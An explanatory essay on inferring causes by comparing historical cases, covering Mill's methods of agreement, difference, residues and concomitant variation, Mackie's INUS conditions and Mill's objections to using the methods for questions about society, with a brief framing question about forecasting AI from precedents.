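# Inferring causes by comparing historical cases, from Mill's methods to precedents for AI

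## What it means to find a cause by comparing cases

The comparative historical method is a way of looking for causes in the past. A researcher compares events or societies where an outcome occurred with others where it did not, and asks what the first group shares and the second lacks. Historians and sociologists have applied the method to revolutions, the rise of democracy and economic growth. Planners, investors and forecasters use a looser version when they argue that something new will develop as earlier things did.

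The looser version can mislead because a new case resembles old ones in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with how the old ones turned out. Suppose someone expects a new railway to lose money because two earlier railways did. The earlier ones may have lost money because of the terrain, the financing, or a rival canal. If the canal was the cause and the new line has no canal beside it, then its similar terrain and financing are no reason to expect a loss.

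### Striking out conditions

An invented example shows how comparison is meant to sort the resemblances. Town E is about to get a bypass, a road that takes through traffic around the centre, and its shopkeepers want to know whether their shops will survive. Four nearby towns built bypasses twenty years ago, and in two of them most of the shops in the centre closed within a decade. Each town is a *case*, one of the instances being compared. The closing of the shops is the *outcome*, the thing to explain. A *condition* is a feature of a case that might help to cause the outcome, and the table lists four. The four nearby towns are *precedents*, past cases that people use to argue about a new one, and Town E is the *target*, the new case.

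| Town | Supermarket on the outskirts | Parking charges in the centre | Under 20,000 people | Railway station | Most shops closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no | yes | no |
| E (target) | yes | yes | no | yes | ? |

Counting resemblances doesn't help the shopkeepers, because Town E matches each of the four older towns on exactly two of the four conditions. A pessimist can cite A and B with as much justification as an optimist can cite C and D.

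Ruling out conditions works better. Town B had no parking charges and still lost its shops, so the charges are not needed. Town A had no station and lost its shops too, so a station is not needed either. Towns A and B are both small, so small size may be needed, but Town C is also small and kept its shops, so small size alone is not enough. That leaves the supermarket, which is present in both towns that lost their shops and absent from both that kept them. All four towns have a bypass, so it cannot explain why they differ. *The Distinctiveness of Comparative Social Science* (Ragin, 1987) recounts how Alexis de Tocqueville reasoned in the same way about the customs of America, France and England: a language that the English and the Americans share cannot explain how they differ. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill turned this kind of reasoning into formal rules.

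Researchers can sometimes use the same method to rule out a cause in real cases very quickly. Across a large sample of countries, richer ones are more likely to be democracies, but India and Costa Rica became democracies while poor. A researcher explaining democracy in those two countries can therefore set economic development aside, at least in its usual role. The example comes from Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*.

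### Kinds of cause

Whether Town E should worry depends on what kind of cause the supermarket is.

A *necessary condition* is one without which the outcome does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a key, which a person needs to open a locked front door without violence. A *sufficient condition* is a condition, or combination of conditions, that always brings about the outcome. Falling into a lake is sufficient for getting wet but not necessary, since rain also makes a person wet. In the table, the supermarket fits both definitions, because no town lost its shops without one and every older town that had one lost them. Small size fits only the definition of a necessary condition.

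Most everyday causes are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of a house that burns down. A short circuit, oxygen in the air, the lack of a sprinkler system and some further circumstances are together enough to destroy the house. The short circuit alone is not enough. It is not necessary either, because an arsonist with petrol or a burning tree falling on the roof could also have started the fire. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition: an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The other conditions in the set would not be enough without the short circuit, but a different set could also burn the house down. Philosophers use the term *plurality of causes* when an outcome can come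 about in several ways like this.

Conditions in a package can also *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. A short circuit that destroys a house without sprinklers may only scorch a wall in a house that has them. *Comparative-historical analysis in contemporary political science* (Thelen and Mahoney, 2015) gives a political example. Guillermo O'Donnell, writing in 1973, found that economic development, conventionally thought to favour democracy, helped to bring on harsh military rule in South America in the 1960s and 1970s. He traced the difference to the setting, in which popular groups had mobilised and technocrats were gaining influence.

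Town E is hard to forecast because a supermarket's effect may depend on the size of the town. Towns A and B had a supermarket and were also small, and none of the older towns combined a supermarket with a larger population. Supermarkets may empty any town centre, or they may do so only in small towns, where the shops have few customers to spare. The four precedents fit both accounts, which give opposite forecasts for Town E. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and the precedents cover four of them.

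Ragin describes the same difficulty in a real argument. The argument is that British voters divide by class because Britain has been industrial for a long time, has a history of class conflict, and had that conflict while its present political system was growing. A strict test of whether all three conditions are needed together would require democracies with each of the eight possible combinations of present and absent conditions, and some of those combinations do not exist.

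The discussion so far has assumed *deterministic* causation, in which the same full set of conditions always gives the same result. A *probabilistic* cause only makes its effect more likely. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it, because smokers are more likely to develop it than non-smokers, or P(cancer | smoking) > P(cancer | no smoking), where the bar means "given". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two reasons why a cause and its effect may not always occur together. Circumstances differ from person to person (some smokers have a genetic susceptibility, and some non-smokers have breathed asbestos), or some events may be undetermined even given the full set of conditions.

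This distinction determines how much we can conclude from a single case. One thriving high street with a supermarket nearby refutes the claim that supermarkets always close shops, but not the claim that they raise the odds of closure, just as one healthy old smoker doesn't show that smoking is harmless. The usual methods for comparing a few cases rest on necessary and sufficient causes, as Mahoney and Terrie point out, so one or two cases can be enough to eliminate an explanation.

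### Evidence from inside a case, from large samples and from experiments

So far the shopkeepers have used only *cross-case comparison*, looking at which conditions go with which outcomes across towns. *Within-case evidence* concerns the sequence of events inside a single case. Suppose the records of Town A show that half its shops had closed before the supermarket opened. The table stays the same, but the supermarket cannot have closed those shops. Suppose instead that the grocers' takings collapsed in the month it opened, and that the butcher's and baker's takings then fell as fewer people came into the centre. The shopkeepers then have some of the steps by which the supermarket did the damage, and a much better reason to believe that it did.

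Social scientists call the search for such steps process tracing. Mahoney and Terrie liken it to detective work, in which some evidence counts more than the rest and a single alibi can clear a suspect. Within-case evidence can also be plentiful and statistical. Mahoney and Terrie describe a researcher who suspects that changes in grain prices helped cause peasant revolts in eighteenth-century France by lowering rural wages. The researcher might run a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity moves with another, on French prices and wages. The data could include a great many observations, all from one case, France. In practice, scholars with three or four cases use comparison to rule out some candidate causes and process tracing to assess the rest.

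Statistical work on large samples answers a different question. A statistician with figures for a thousand towns would estimate the average effect of a supermarket on the number of shops. A town that differed from the average for some local reason would count as noise, and the estimate could still be sound. Someone who compares four towns has to explain why each one lost or kept its shops. The two answers can differ, because a condition that promotes an outcome on average may work against it in a particular case, as development did in the South American countries O'Donnell studied.

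If two combinations of conditions lead to revolution, one often and the other seldom, the comparative method keeps both, while a statistical analysis may miss the rare one. Ragin adds that examining every combination of seven conditions statistically would require estimating more than a hundred interaction effects, which takes far more cases than most historical subjects offer.

In an experiment, the researcher creates the difference between the cases instead of finding it. The mercury in a barometer falls before a storm, so someone who only compared stormy days with calm ones could not rule out that the fall causes the storm. An experiment can rule it out, because if the researcher lowers the mercury by some other means, without changing the weather, no storm follows. But researchers cannot assign revolutions or constitutions to countries at random. Thelen and Mahoney give the example of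 whether coercion or buying off opponents keeps authoritarian regimes in power, a question that technical, ethical and financial obstacles prevent researchers from testing by experiment. Researchers can sometimes run a small-scale experiment instead. In one study of whether a leader's status helps to win cooperation, participants earned "status" by their scores in trivia games, though how much that reveals about presidents is open to doubt.

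In 1971, the political scientist Arend Lijphart compared these methods in a scheme that Collier (1993) reviews in *The Comparative Method*. Lijphart defined the comparative method as the analysis of at least two cases, but too few for conventional statistics. He judged it better than a single case study at deciding between rival explanations, but worse than statistics or experiment. He recommended it largely because it suited scholars without the time or money to gather good data on many countries. Later writers have defended small comparisons more strongly, arguing in part that a concept such as "democracy" starts to lose its meaning when researchers apply it to too many dissimilar countries.

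### Comparative historical sociology

Scholars in comparative historical sociology and the neighbouring parts of political science have thought hardest about this kind of comparison. Mahoney and Rueschemeyer (2003), in *Comparative Historical Analysis in the Social Sciences*, trace the tradition back to Adam Smith, Tocqueville and Karl Marx, and define it by its concern with causes, its attention to processes over time and its systematic comparison of cases in their context. Researchers in this tradition ask large questions, such as why revolutions break out, how states form, why some countries become democracies and others dictatorships, and what makes economies develop. They usually limit these questions to particular times and places. Gregory Luebbert, for instance, asked only why some European countries between the world wars became liberal, others fascist and others social democratic.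 The case is most often a country, though it can be a region, a social movement or a period within one country's history. The approach is common. Of the 107 recent articles that Mahoney and Terrie sampled from three journals of comparative politics, just under half set out to explain particular outcomes, treated causes as necessary or sufficient, and used process tracing.

These scholars have few cases partly because the outcomes that interest them are rare. Social revolutions, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol defined them in a 1979 study, have happened only a handful of times. Theory can shorten the list further. If an argument about class and voting applies only to democracies with a feudal past, it excludes most countries. Even a researcher who wants to include every country may find, as Ragin notes, that missing data cut a list of more than a hundred by half. Close study also takes time.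 A scholar who follows each country through decades of its history, and wants to know it well enough to judge whether "peasant revolt" means the same thing there as elsewhere, cannot do so for sixty countries. Research of this kind is called a *small-N study* (N stands for the number of cases) and usually covers between two and ten cases.

People often predict what artificial intelligence will do by reasoning from earlier technologies and institutions, from the conquest of one society by another, or from the rise of one species over others. There are few such precedents but many resemblances between them and AI, and AI, like Town E, may combine conditions that no precedent combined. How far can comparing cases show which of the resemblances are causally relevant?

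## Mill's five methods and what each one eliminates

The shopkeepers in the bypass example reasoned by elimination. They ruled out any condition that was absent in a town that lost its shops or present in a town that kept them. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, Mill set out five methods for this kind of reasoning, each with a rule he called a canon. He used capital letters for conditions and small letters for what followed them, so "ABC followed by abc" means that conditions A, B and C were present and that a, b and c then occurred. The task is to work out which condition caused which result.

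### Agreement and difference

The *method of agreement* compares cases that share an outcome. If they have only one condition in common, that condition is the cause of the outcome (or its effect). Suppose conditions ABC are followed by outcomes abc, and ADE by ade. B and C were missing the second time and a occurred anyway, so neither can be the cause of a. D and E were missing the first time, so they are ruled out too, which leaves only A. Mill's example is crystalline substances, which have little in common except that they all solidified from a melt or a solution.

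This shows only that A came before a in every case examined. Day always comes before night without causing it, because both result from something else, and the same may be true of A and a. The researcher may also have missed another condition that the cases share, just as people used pumps long before they realised that atmospheric pressure was raising the water. Mill therefore wanted researchers to produce A themselves and see whether a followed, as Sir James Hall did when he made artificial marble by cooling its melted ingredients under immense pressure.

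The *method of difference* compares a case that has the outcome with a case that lacks it but shares every circumstance except one. If ABC is followed by abc, and BC by bc, then a is absent when A is absent. B and C cannot be enough to produce a, because both were present when a did not occur. Mill concludes that A is the cause of a or a necessary part of the cause, since A may have worked only in combination with B or C.

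Mill's everyday example of the method of difference is a man shot through the heart. He was in full health a moment earlier, and nothing else had changed. Experiments use the same logic. If someone plunges a bird into carbon dioxide and it suffocates, little else has had time to happen to it. Mackie (1967), in *Mill's Methods of Induction*, adds an unplanned case. The physicist Henri Becquerel got a burn while carrying a bottle of radium in his pocket. The radium was the only relevant difference between the burnt part of his body and the rest, and between the time the burn appeared and the time before.

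The method of agreement eliminates any condition that can be absent when the outcome occurs. The method of difference identifies a condition as the cause, or part of it, if removing the condition also removes the outcome. This gives positive evidence that the condition matters, whereas a condition that survives the method of agreement has merely not been ruled out. However, the method of difference does not rule out B and C, which were present in both cases and may also be needed.

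The method of difference also requires the cases to match much more closely. If the researcher overlooks a second difference between them, the conclusion may be wrong. Someone who uses the method of agreement and overlooks a second shared condition can still say truly that A was present every time. Mill thought that cases seldom match closely enough in nature for the method of difference, so he assigned it mainly to experiments and left agreement for subjects where experiments are impossible. But agreement, unlike difference, can also fail when the outcome had different causes in different cases.

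Agreement is still a good test of the claim that a condition is necessary, because one case of the outcome without the condition refutes it. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* therefore advises researchers testing such claims to choose cases in which the outcome occurred.

### The joint method and the cause of dew

A researcher who can't find a matching pair can use agreement twice, first on cases with the outcome and then on cases without it. Mill called this the *joint method* of agreement and difference, or the indirect method of difference. Suppose again that ABC is followed by abc and ADE by ade, and also that BD is followed by bd and CE by ce. The first two cases share only A. The last two lack a, and A is the only condition missing from both. The method of difference doesn't apply here because no two of the four cases match in everything except A. The shopkeepers' reasoning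 about the four towns was a loose version of the joint method.

Mill's main example, taken from the astronomer John Herschel, is Dr Wells's explanation of dew. Moisture like dew forms on a cold stone when someone breathes on it, on a glass of fresh well water in hot weather, and on the inside of windows when rain or hail suddenly chills the air outdoors. In each case the wet object is colder than the air touching it. To check whether this holds for dew at night, observers laid one thermometer on the dewed surface and hung another just above it. The surface was always colder. So far the argument uses the method of agreement, which leaves open whether the cold causes the dew, the dew causes the cold, or something else causes both.

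The next step was to look at things that stay dry. Polished metal collects no dew while glass collects plenty, but metal and glass differ in far too many ways for the method of difference. The investigators therefore varied the materials and surfaces systematically:

- Among polished surfaces of various materials, those that conducted heat worst collected the most dew.
- When one material had several kinds of surface, those that radiated heat fastest collected the most.
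- Loose materials such as wool and cotton collected more than stone or metal. They also happen to be poor conductors.

Everything that collected a lot of dew lost heat from its surface faster than the object could replace it, either because the surface radiated heat quickly or because it received little from inside. As far as anyone could see, these objects had nothing else in common. The things that stayed dry had nothing in common except that they lacked this property. The comparison also showed that the cold causes the dew rather than the reverse, because such a surface would become colder than the night air whether or not any dew formed.

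Mill admitted that nobody could be sure the dewed objects had nothing else in common, and he didn't rest the theory on the joint method alone. Physicists already knew that air can hold less water vapour as it cools, so air next to a cold surface must eventually give some up. This also explained why no dew forms in very dry air, a condition left out of the comparisons. An experimenter can produce dew by cooling an object far enough. Dew also begins to form when the clouds part for a few minutes on an overcast night, and it often evaporates once they close again. Clouds warm the ground by radiating heat towards it, so a gap in them quickly changes one condition and leaves the rest as they were, which provides the matching pair of cases that the method of difference requires without an experiment.

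### Residues and concomitant variation

In the *method of residues*, the researcher subtracts what known causes explain and attributes the remainder to whatever condition is left. If ABC is followed by abc, and earlier work has shown that A produces a and B produces b, then C must produce c. This is a form of the method of difference in which the researcher infers one of the two cases instead of observing it. Here, the known laws imply that AB without C would give only ab.

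The speed of sound is one of Mill's examples. Sound travelled faster than physicists had calculated, and the difference puzzled them for a long time. Pierre-Simon Laplace then suggested that each vibration heats the air by compressing it, and he and others calculated that this heat accounted for the whole difference.

The method depends on C being the only condition left. In another of Mill's examples, also from Herschel, Encke's comet kept returning slightly earlier than gravity alone would predict, and astronomers attributed this to a thin medium in space that resisted its motion. They now attribute it to gas escaping from the comet and pushing on it. The earlier astronomers had subtracted the effect of gravity correctly but had not considered the right explanation for the remainder. The method also assumes that effects add up. If C does something in the presence of A and B that it would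 not do alone, then, as Mackie points out, the remainder is due to the combination.

The *method of concomitant variation* is for conditions that a researcher can change but not remove. No one can remove the moon to see whether the tides stop, but the time and place of high water shift with the moon's position. Mill took this as ample evidence that the moon is at least part of the cause. In Mill's notation, A increases while B and C stay the same, and a then increases while b and c stay the same. B and C cannot explain the change in a, because neither changed.

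We can conclude that A and a are causally connected, but not that A causes a, since both may depend on something else. Sometimes an experiment can settle the direction. Heating a body makes it expand, but expanding a body of air with a pump generally cools it, so the heat causes the expansion and not the reverse.

Mill also warned against extending such a relation too far. Two different laws can give almost the same numbers over a narrow range and very different ones outside it, and Herschel reported that formulas for the pressure of steam and the resistance of fluids had nearly always failed outside the range of the measurements they were based on. Extrapolation is safer when the observations come close to the limiting case. A pendulum ordinarily stops within minutes, but Jean-Charles de Borda kept one swinging for more than thirty hours by reducing friction and removing most of the air.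 The slowing decreased in step with the obstacles, so it was reasonable to conclude that a body with no obstacles would never slow down.

### What the methods take for granted

The hidden premises are easier to see in an example from *A Preferred Treatment of Mill's Methods* (van Heuveln, 2000), which imagines an outbreak of food poisoning in a student dining hall.

| Student | Fries | Steak | Beans | Pasta | Ill |
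|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| John | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tom | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Mary | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The method of agreement points to the beans because they are the only food that Carla and John both ate. The method of difference also points to the beans, because Carla and Mary ate the same meal apart from them. The joint method gives the same result, because the beans are also the only food that Tom and Mary both avoided. Van Heuveln found that many modern textbooks get the joint method wrong. They describe it as agreement plus difference, which here would mean comparing Carla with John and then Carla with Mary. Mill meant it for situations that lack a case like Mary's, which matches Carla's except for the beans.

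These inferences could all be mistaken. The list of possible causes must include the true one. If Carla and John had also drunk from a jug that the other two left alone, and the jug was not on the list, it might be to blame. The conditions must also be able to vary separately. If the kitchen always served the beans in the same sauce, the investigator could not separate the effects of the beans and the sauce by comparing diners. Finally, the records must be correct. If John had wrongly reported eating no beans, the investigator would have ruled out the real cause.

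The relation must also be deterministic; otherwise, we would wrongly rule out the beans as the cause if one student ate them and stayed healthy. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, notes that errors in the records have a similar effect because they make even a deterministic relation look probabilistic. These premises are plausible for one meal in one dining hall, but much less so for a country's history.

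### Mackie's reconstruction

The table also supports the conclusion only if we assume something about the form of the cause. Perhaps steak made John ill and fries made Carla ill. Perhaps beans are harmless unless someone eats them with pasta. Mackie dealt with this by writing the assumption down as a premise. The premise is that the outcome has some necessary and sufficient condition, made up from a stated list of possible causes. With that premise in place the methods become valid deductions, which means that if the premise and the observations are true, the conclusion must be true. Mackie then weakened the premise step by step to see how much of the conclusion survived. Applied to the dining hall, four of his versions give these results:

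| What the cause may be | Carla and John (agreement) | Carla and Mary (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| One food | Beans | Beans |
| One food, or several eaten together | Beans | Beans, alone or together with fries, pasta or both |
| One food, or any one of several | Undecided | Beans are enough, but steak may be too |
| Any mixture of these, including the absence of a food | Undecided | Beans are part of at least one combination that is enough |

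The method of agreement fails once we allow that different foods could have made different people ill. The method of difference still supports a conclusion under the weakest premise. Mary stayed well, so no combination sufficient for illness was complete in her case. Any combination without beans was also incomplete in Carla's case, because the two meals were otherwise the same. But Carla fell ill, so some sufficient combination was complete in her case, and it must have included the beans.

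This proves that the beans are at least an INUS condition, like the short circuit in the burning house. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, introduced the term for a factor that is not enough by itself but is a "necessary" part of a combination that is. A later version, described in Strevens (2007), *Mackie Remixed*, replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant", which is more accurate because some other food might have had the same effect as the beans. The outcome occurs exactly when (AX or Y) holds, where A is the beans, X is whatever else has to accompany them, and Y covers every other way of falling ill. The comparison of Carla and Mary identifies A without revealing X or Y. Mackie argued that most everyday causal knowledge is incomplete in this way. We know that sweets cause tooth decay, but we can't list everything that has to accompany them or every other way in which teeth decay.

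Under the weakest premise, an investigator would need eight students who ate beans and fell ill, one for each possible combination of the other three foods, to show by the method of agreement that beans are always enough to cause the illness. Finding the complete cause would require cases of all sixteen possible meals.

For Mackie, a cause is always relative to a *field*, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he developed cancer when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, the bypass couldn't explain the difference between the shopkeepers' towns, because every town they compared had one. It might still have done harm, but to find out they would have needed to look at towns without one.

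Mackie's reconstruction still requires judgement, because the list of possible causes is an assumption that needs support. Mackie thought that investigators would tend to discover a bad list. If the jug was the cause and nobody had listed it, sooner or later two students with identical recorded meals would have different outcomes, and the investigator would have to look for another cause. Investigators can only correct the list this way if they have a steady supply of new cases.

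### Most similar and most different cases

Two countries never differ in just one respect, but Mackie showed that the method of difference still yields a weaker conclusion in such cases. If Carla had eaten ice cream as well as beans, and Mary neither, the comparison would show that at least one of the two foods played a part. Further comparisons can then narrow down the cause, just as people could learn first that wine makes them drunk and later that the alcohol in it is responsible. But two countries may differ in so many respects that knowing the cause is somewhere among them is not very useful.

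Political scientists try to keep the cluster small by choosing cases carefully. In a *most similar* design, as most writers use the term, the researcher picks cases that are alike in many ways but had different outcomes, and looks for what sets them apart. This approximates the method of difference. Towns A and C from the bypass example would make a reasonable pair. Both were small and had parking charges, but only A lost its shops. Among the listed factors, they differed only in that A had a supermarket and C had a station, so the comparison narrows the candidates to those two.

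In a *most different* design, the researcher picks cases that differ in most ways but had the same outcome, and looks for what they share. This approximates the method of agreement. The shopkeepers' comparison of Towns A and B, which ruled out parking charges and the station, worked the same way.

The names are easy to mix up because "most different" cases go with the method of agreement and "most similar" cases with the method of difference. Authors also use them inconsistently. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune advocated "most similar" and "most different" designs in 1970, but Sekhon describes the first as a version of agreement and the second as a weak version of difference, the reverse of the usual pairing. Sekhon also complains that many researchers who say they use the method of difference actually use the weaker joint method. To tell which method a study uses,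 it is safer to ignore the label and check whether the cases had the same outcome and, if not, how closely they match in everything else.

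## Why Mill rejected these methods for the study of society

Mill thought nobody could use his methods to find the causes of a nation's wealth, freedom or security. Politicians of his day argued that keeping out foreign goods must make a country rich, because England had kept them out and flourished. In the later chapters of *A System of Logic*, Mill explains that this would be a bad argument even if they had carefully compared many countries, because the same outcome can come about in different ways and many causes usually contribute to it at once.

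### Plurality of causes

Suppose again that ABC and ADE are both followed by the effect a. The method of agreement identifies A as the cause, because it is the only condition they share. But C may have produced a in one case and E in the other, in which case A had nothing to do with either. Mill's example is two extremely generous people whose upbringings were alike in only one respect. That shared feature need not explain their generosity, because many kinds of upbringing can make a person generous.

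More cases help if they are varied. If AFG and AHK are also followed by a, then either A is responsible or a had a different cause every time, and the second explanation becomes harder to believe with each new case. Mill thought that enough varied cases could make a connection between A and a practically certain, though both might still result from something else. Once the facts are secure, further cases of the same kind add nothing, but a single case that lacks a condition all the others shared does add evidence.

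The method of difference avoids the problem that an effect can have several possible causes. If adding A to circumstances BC brings about the effect a, then A played a part in this instance, even if many other things can produce a elsewhere.

The joint method avoids it too, in principle. Suppose the cases without a have nothing in common except that they lack A. If B could also produce a, then B would have to be missing from all of those cases too, so they would share two absences instead of one. So A must be the only possible cause. In practice, it is hard to establish what a large, mixed group of cases lacks. Someone who wanted to know why some substances are transparent would learn little by asking what all the opaque ones have in common. It is easier to find a feature that the few transparent substances share and then check whether the opaque ones lack it.

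### When effects add up

According to Mill, causes that act together can combine in two ways. In the first, they produce something new, as when hydrogen and oxygen form water, which behaves like neither gas. Experiments can deal with this kind of combination because the new result is easy to recognise. In the second, each cause still has its own effect and the effects add up, as when two forces push on the same body. If the forces are equal and opposite, the body stays still, and someone who watched only the body would see no sign of either force.

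Mill therefore wanted causal laws to state what a cause *tends* to do. An upward pull of one ton will not lift a three-ton weight, but it reduces the weight's reading on a scale by one ton, and the weight will rise if another force adds slightly more than two tons. So a cause can operate fully even when its usual result does not appear. A country that imposed tariffs and stayed poor would not refute the claim that tariffs promote wealth, because it might have been even poorer without them.

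To illustrate the difficulty, Mill asked how doctors could find out whether mercury cures a disease. Recovery depends on many influences, so some patients will recover without mercury and others will take it and stay ill. Hospital records might show slightly more recoveries among patients who took it, but Mill thought such a difference had little value even as a guide to practice.

Medical trials have since shown that Mill was too pessimistic about such differences. Researchers now assign patients to treatments at random, which balances the other influences on average, so a modest difference in recovery rates can be good evidence. Mill did accept that direct trials had proved a few remedies, such as quinine and lime juice, because these remedies worked so often and against such strong obstacles.

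Mill expected politics to be harder to study than medicine, because nearly everything that happens in a society affects its wealth or security. Even a ruler who could experiment freely on nations would not solve the problem, because a new law takes time to have a visible effect, and by then many other influences have changed.

### Do tariffs make a nation rich?

To test the methods, Mill asked whether restrictions on imports increase national wealth. He tried each method in turn, imagining an investigator who knew everything that historical records could establish.

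To test whether restricting imports makes a nation richer, the method of difference requires two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, except that one restricts imports more. If such a pair existed, any difference in their wealth would be due to trade policy. Mill argued that no such pair could exist even in theory, because a nation's trade policy has causes of its own. If one nation adopted a tariff and the other did not, their circumstances, interests or opinions must already have differed, and those differences could also affect their wealth.

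This objection is weaker when outsiders impose the difference. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea along a line of latitude, so earlier differences between the people on either side had little to do with the division. The later gap in wealth between North and South is much better evidence about institutions than a gap between two countries that chose their own. But the two governments came to differ in almost every policy, so we can learn little from the comparison about tariffs in particular.

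To test the joint method, Mill imagined a case more favorable than any investigator could hope to find. One nation restricts imports, and two others have nothing in common except free trade. Each free-trading nation shares some of the restrictive nation's other circumstances, and together they share all of them. If both are poorer, neither set of circumstances seems able to explain the restrictive nation's wealth, so the tariff appears to be the cause. But suppose that each of four advantages adds one point to a nation's wealth and a tariff *subtracts* one. If the restrictive nation has all four advantages and each free-trading nation has two, the restrictive nation scores three and the others score two, even though the tariff reduced its wealth.

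| Nation | Harbours | Coal | Skilled workers | Stable government | Tariff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Q | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| R | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

Nation P is the richest and the only one with a tariff, but the tariff makes it poorer than it would otherwise be. Q has harbours and coal, and R has skilled workers and stable government, but neither is as rich as P because neither has all four advantages, as P does. The joint method can deal with several alternative causes when each is sufficient alone, but not with partial causes that add up.

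The method of agreement does worse. Mill thought that even if several prosperous nations had only a tariff in common, this would be practically no evidence that the tariff had made them prosperous. A prosperous nation without coal shows only that coal is not necessary for prosperity. Coal may still have contributed to the wealth of the nations that had it. The shopkeepers in the bypass example should have been equally careful. Town B lost its shops without parking charges, so the charges were not necessary for shops to close, but they may still have helped close the shops in Town A.

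Many causes affect a nation's wealth at the same time, and they also affect one another, so concomitant variation cannot reliably show which cause produced a change. A bad harvest could make the nation poorer just as a helpful tariff rose, which would hide the tariff's benefit. The method would work if each cause in a society had its own distinct effect, so that one governed wealth, another peace and another public virtue. An investigator could then match each effect to the cause that rose and fell with it.

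Using the remaining method, the method of residues, an investigator would subtract what every other cause had contributed to England's wealth and credit the tariff with the rest. But the investigator must first know those contributions, and cannot learn them by comparing nations, because the same objections apply to each cause. They have to come from reasoning about how people behave. If such reasoning can establish the effect of coal or harbours, it can be applied directly to tariffs, making the subtraction unnecessary. Mill added that we may subtract the effects of three or four causes, but never of all causes except one.

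### Coleridge's forecasts from precedent

The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge wrote political essays for the *Morning Post*, and Mill quotes his account of how he made his forecasts. For every great event, Coleridge looked for the past event that most resembled it and read what people had written at the time. He then subtracted the points of difference from the points of likeness, and expected the same result if the likenesses prevailed and a different one if they didn't. He compared France under Napoleon with Rome under the first Caesars, and later wrote about the probable return of the Bourbon kings. When the Spanish revolution began, he used the Dutch revolt against Philip II as his precedent.

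Mill thought this was something like the method of residues. He said that method does not rely on observation alone, because it compares a case with the result of an earlier deduction.

Coleridge could not subtract differences from likenesses without deciding how much each one counted. If he gave them all equal weight, the answer would depend on how finely he divided them. "Both men were successful generals" is one likeness, but it becomes ten if we list ten victories separately. The weights have to come from a view of which features affect the result, so the forecast can be no more reliable than that view.

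Coleridge reported that the method had succeeded, and the Bourbons did return to the French throne in 1814. But a forecaster's short list of his own successes is weak evidence unless we also know about his failures.

### What Mill proposed instead

Mill's main alternative was deduction. The investigator starts with known laws of human behaviour, works out what each cause tends to do, combines these tendencies and checks the result against observation. Astronomers explain planetary motion the same way, by combining separately established laws.

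Mill considered political economy the best social example. Economists assumed that people prefer more wealth to less, though they also dislike work and want to enjoy luxuries now. From this they worked out how competition would set rents, profits and wages, and could then correct the answer for other motives. The conclusions depended on the setting. English economists usually assumed that labourers, capitalists and landlords were three separate classes, but in much of France the people who worked the land also owned it. Economists studying a new country had to start from new premises and work through the argument again.

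Deduction of this kind yields tendencies, not firm predictions. Mill pointed out that nobody could calculate exactly how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and far more than three influences act on a society. He thought knowing tendencies could still guide policy, since a government can encourage conditions that tend to do good without knowing exactly what will follow.

Checking the deductions is also difficult. Suppose a theory predicts what the corn laws, which restricted imports of grain, will do to British industry. Earlier trials and trials in other countries took place in different circumstances, so they are poor tests. The only case that fits the prediction is the one it is about, and the result of that case comes too late to help.

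Mill's solution was to test the theory on other conclusions drawn from the same laws. Economists who want to forecast a country's trade should first be able to explain its present trade. If they cannot, either they lack some of the facts or the theory is inadequate. On this view, past cases are useful for testing the theory behind a forecast, even when none closely resembles the new case. However, people can adjust a theory until it fits a past they already know, which weakens the test.

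Mill thought the chain of causes was too long to calculate for larger questions, such as how one state of society turns into the next. For these questions he reversed the order, as the French philosopher Auguste Comte had done. The investigator first looks for a regularity in history and then asks whether the laws of human nature would make it likely, or at least possible. For example, Mill observed that no large society had ever held together without laws, courts and some organised force, and he thought human nature made this unsurprising.

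Without such an explanation, Mill would extend a historical regularity only to cases very close to those already observed. The immediate causes of a regularity depend on more remote ones, and he warned that we can rely on the regularity in a new case only while those remote causes stay the same.

### How much the argument rules out

Mill's objections show that comparison alone cannot prove what caused a nation's prosperity, but comparison can still support more modest conclusions. One rich free-trading nation is enough to refute the claim that no nation can become rich without a tariff. The effect of a strong enough cause, like quinine in medicine, may be visible despite everything else going on. Comparison can also suggest a theory or show that one is bad.

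The objections are also strongest when many small causes add up to the outcome, as they do for wealth. If the outcome depends on only a few conditions, researchers may learn more from a handful of cases. But they need some reason beyond the comparison itself to assume that only a few conditions matter. Within-case evidence can provide one. A researcher who finds that a tariff raised the price of cloth, that owners then built mills and that wages rose around the mills no longer needs to find a matching nation. The researcher must still assume that higher prices encourage people to build mills, which is the kind of knowledge about behaviour that Mill wanted investigators to start from.

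In 1970 hardly anyone in the social sciences knew of Mill's methods, according to Kurzman (2025) in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*. By about 1980 comparative researchers routinely relied on agreement and difference, despite Mill's objections, and still overlooked the approach he had recommended. Some scholars met his work through extracts. Skocpol and Somers (1980), in *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*, attributed the two methods to Mill by citing an excerpt titled "Two Methods of Comparison" in a 1970 anthology. A reader who knew only the canons could easily miss Mill's objections, which he set out in other chapters.

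The methods had gone out of fashion by the 1990s. Kurzman finds that successful studies have followed Mill in three ways. Some used the methods of agreement and difference, some used the deductive approach that Mill recommended, and others resembled Mill's own empirical research, in which he reached his findings without discussing method much.

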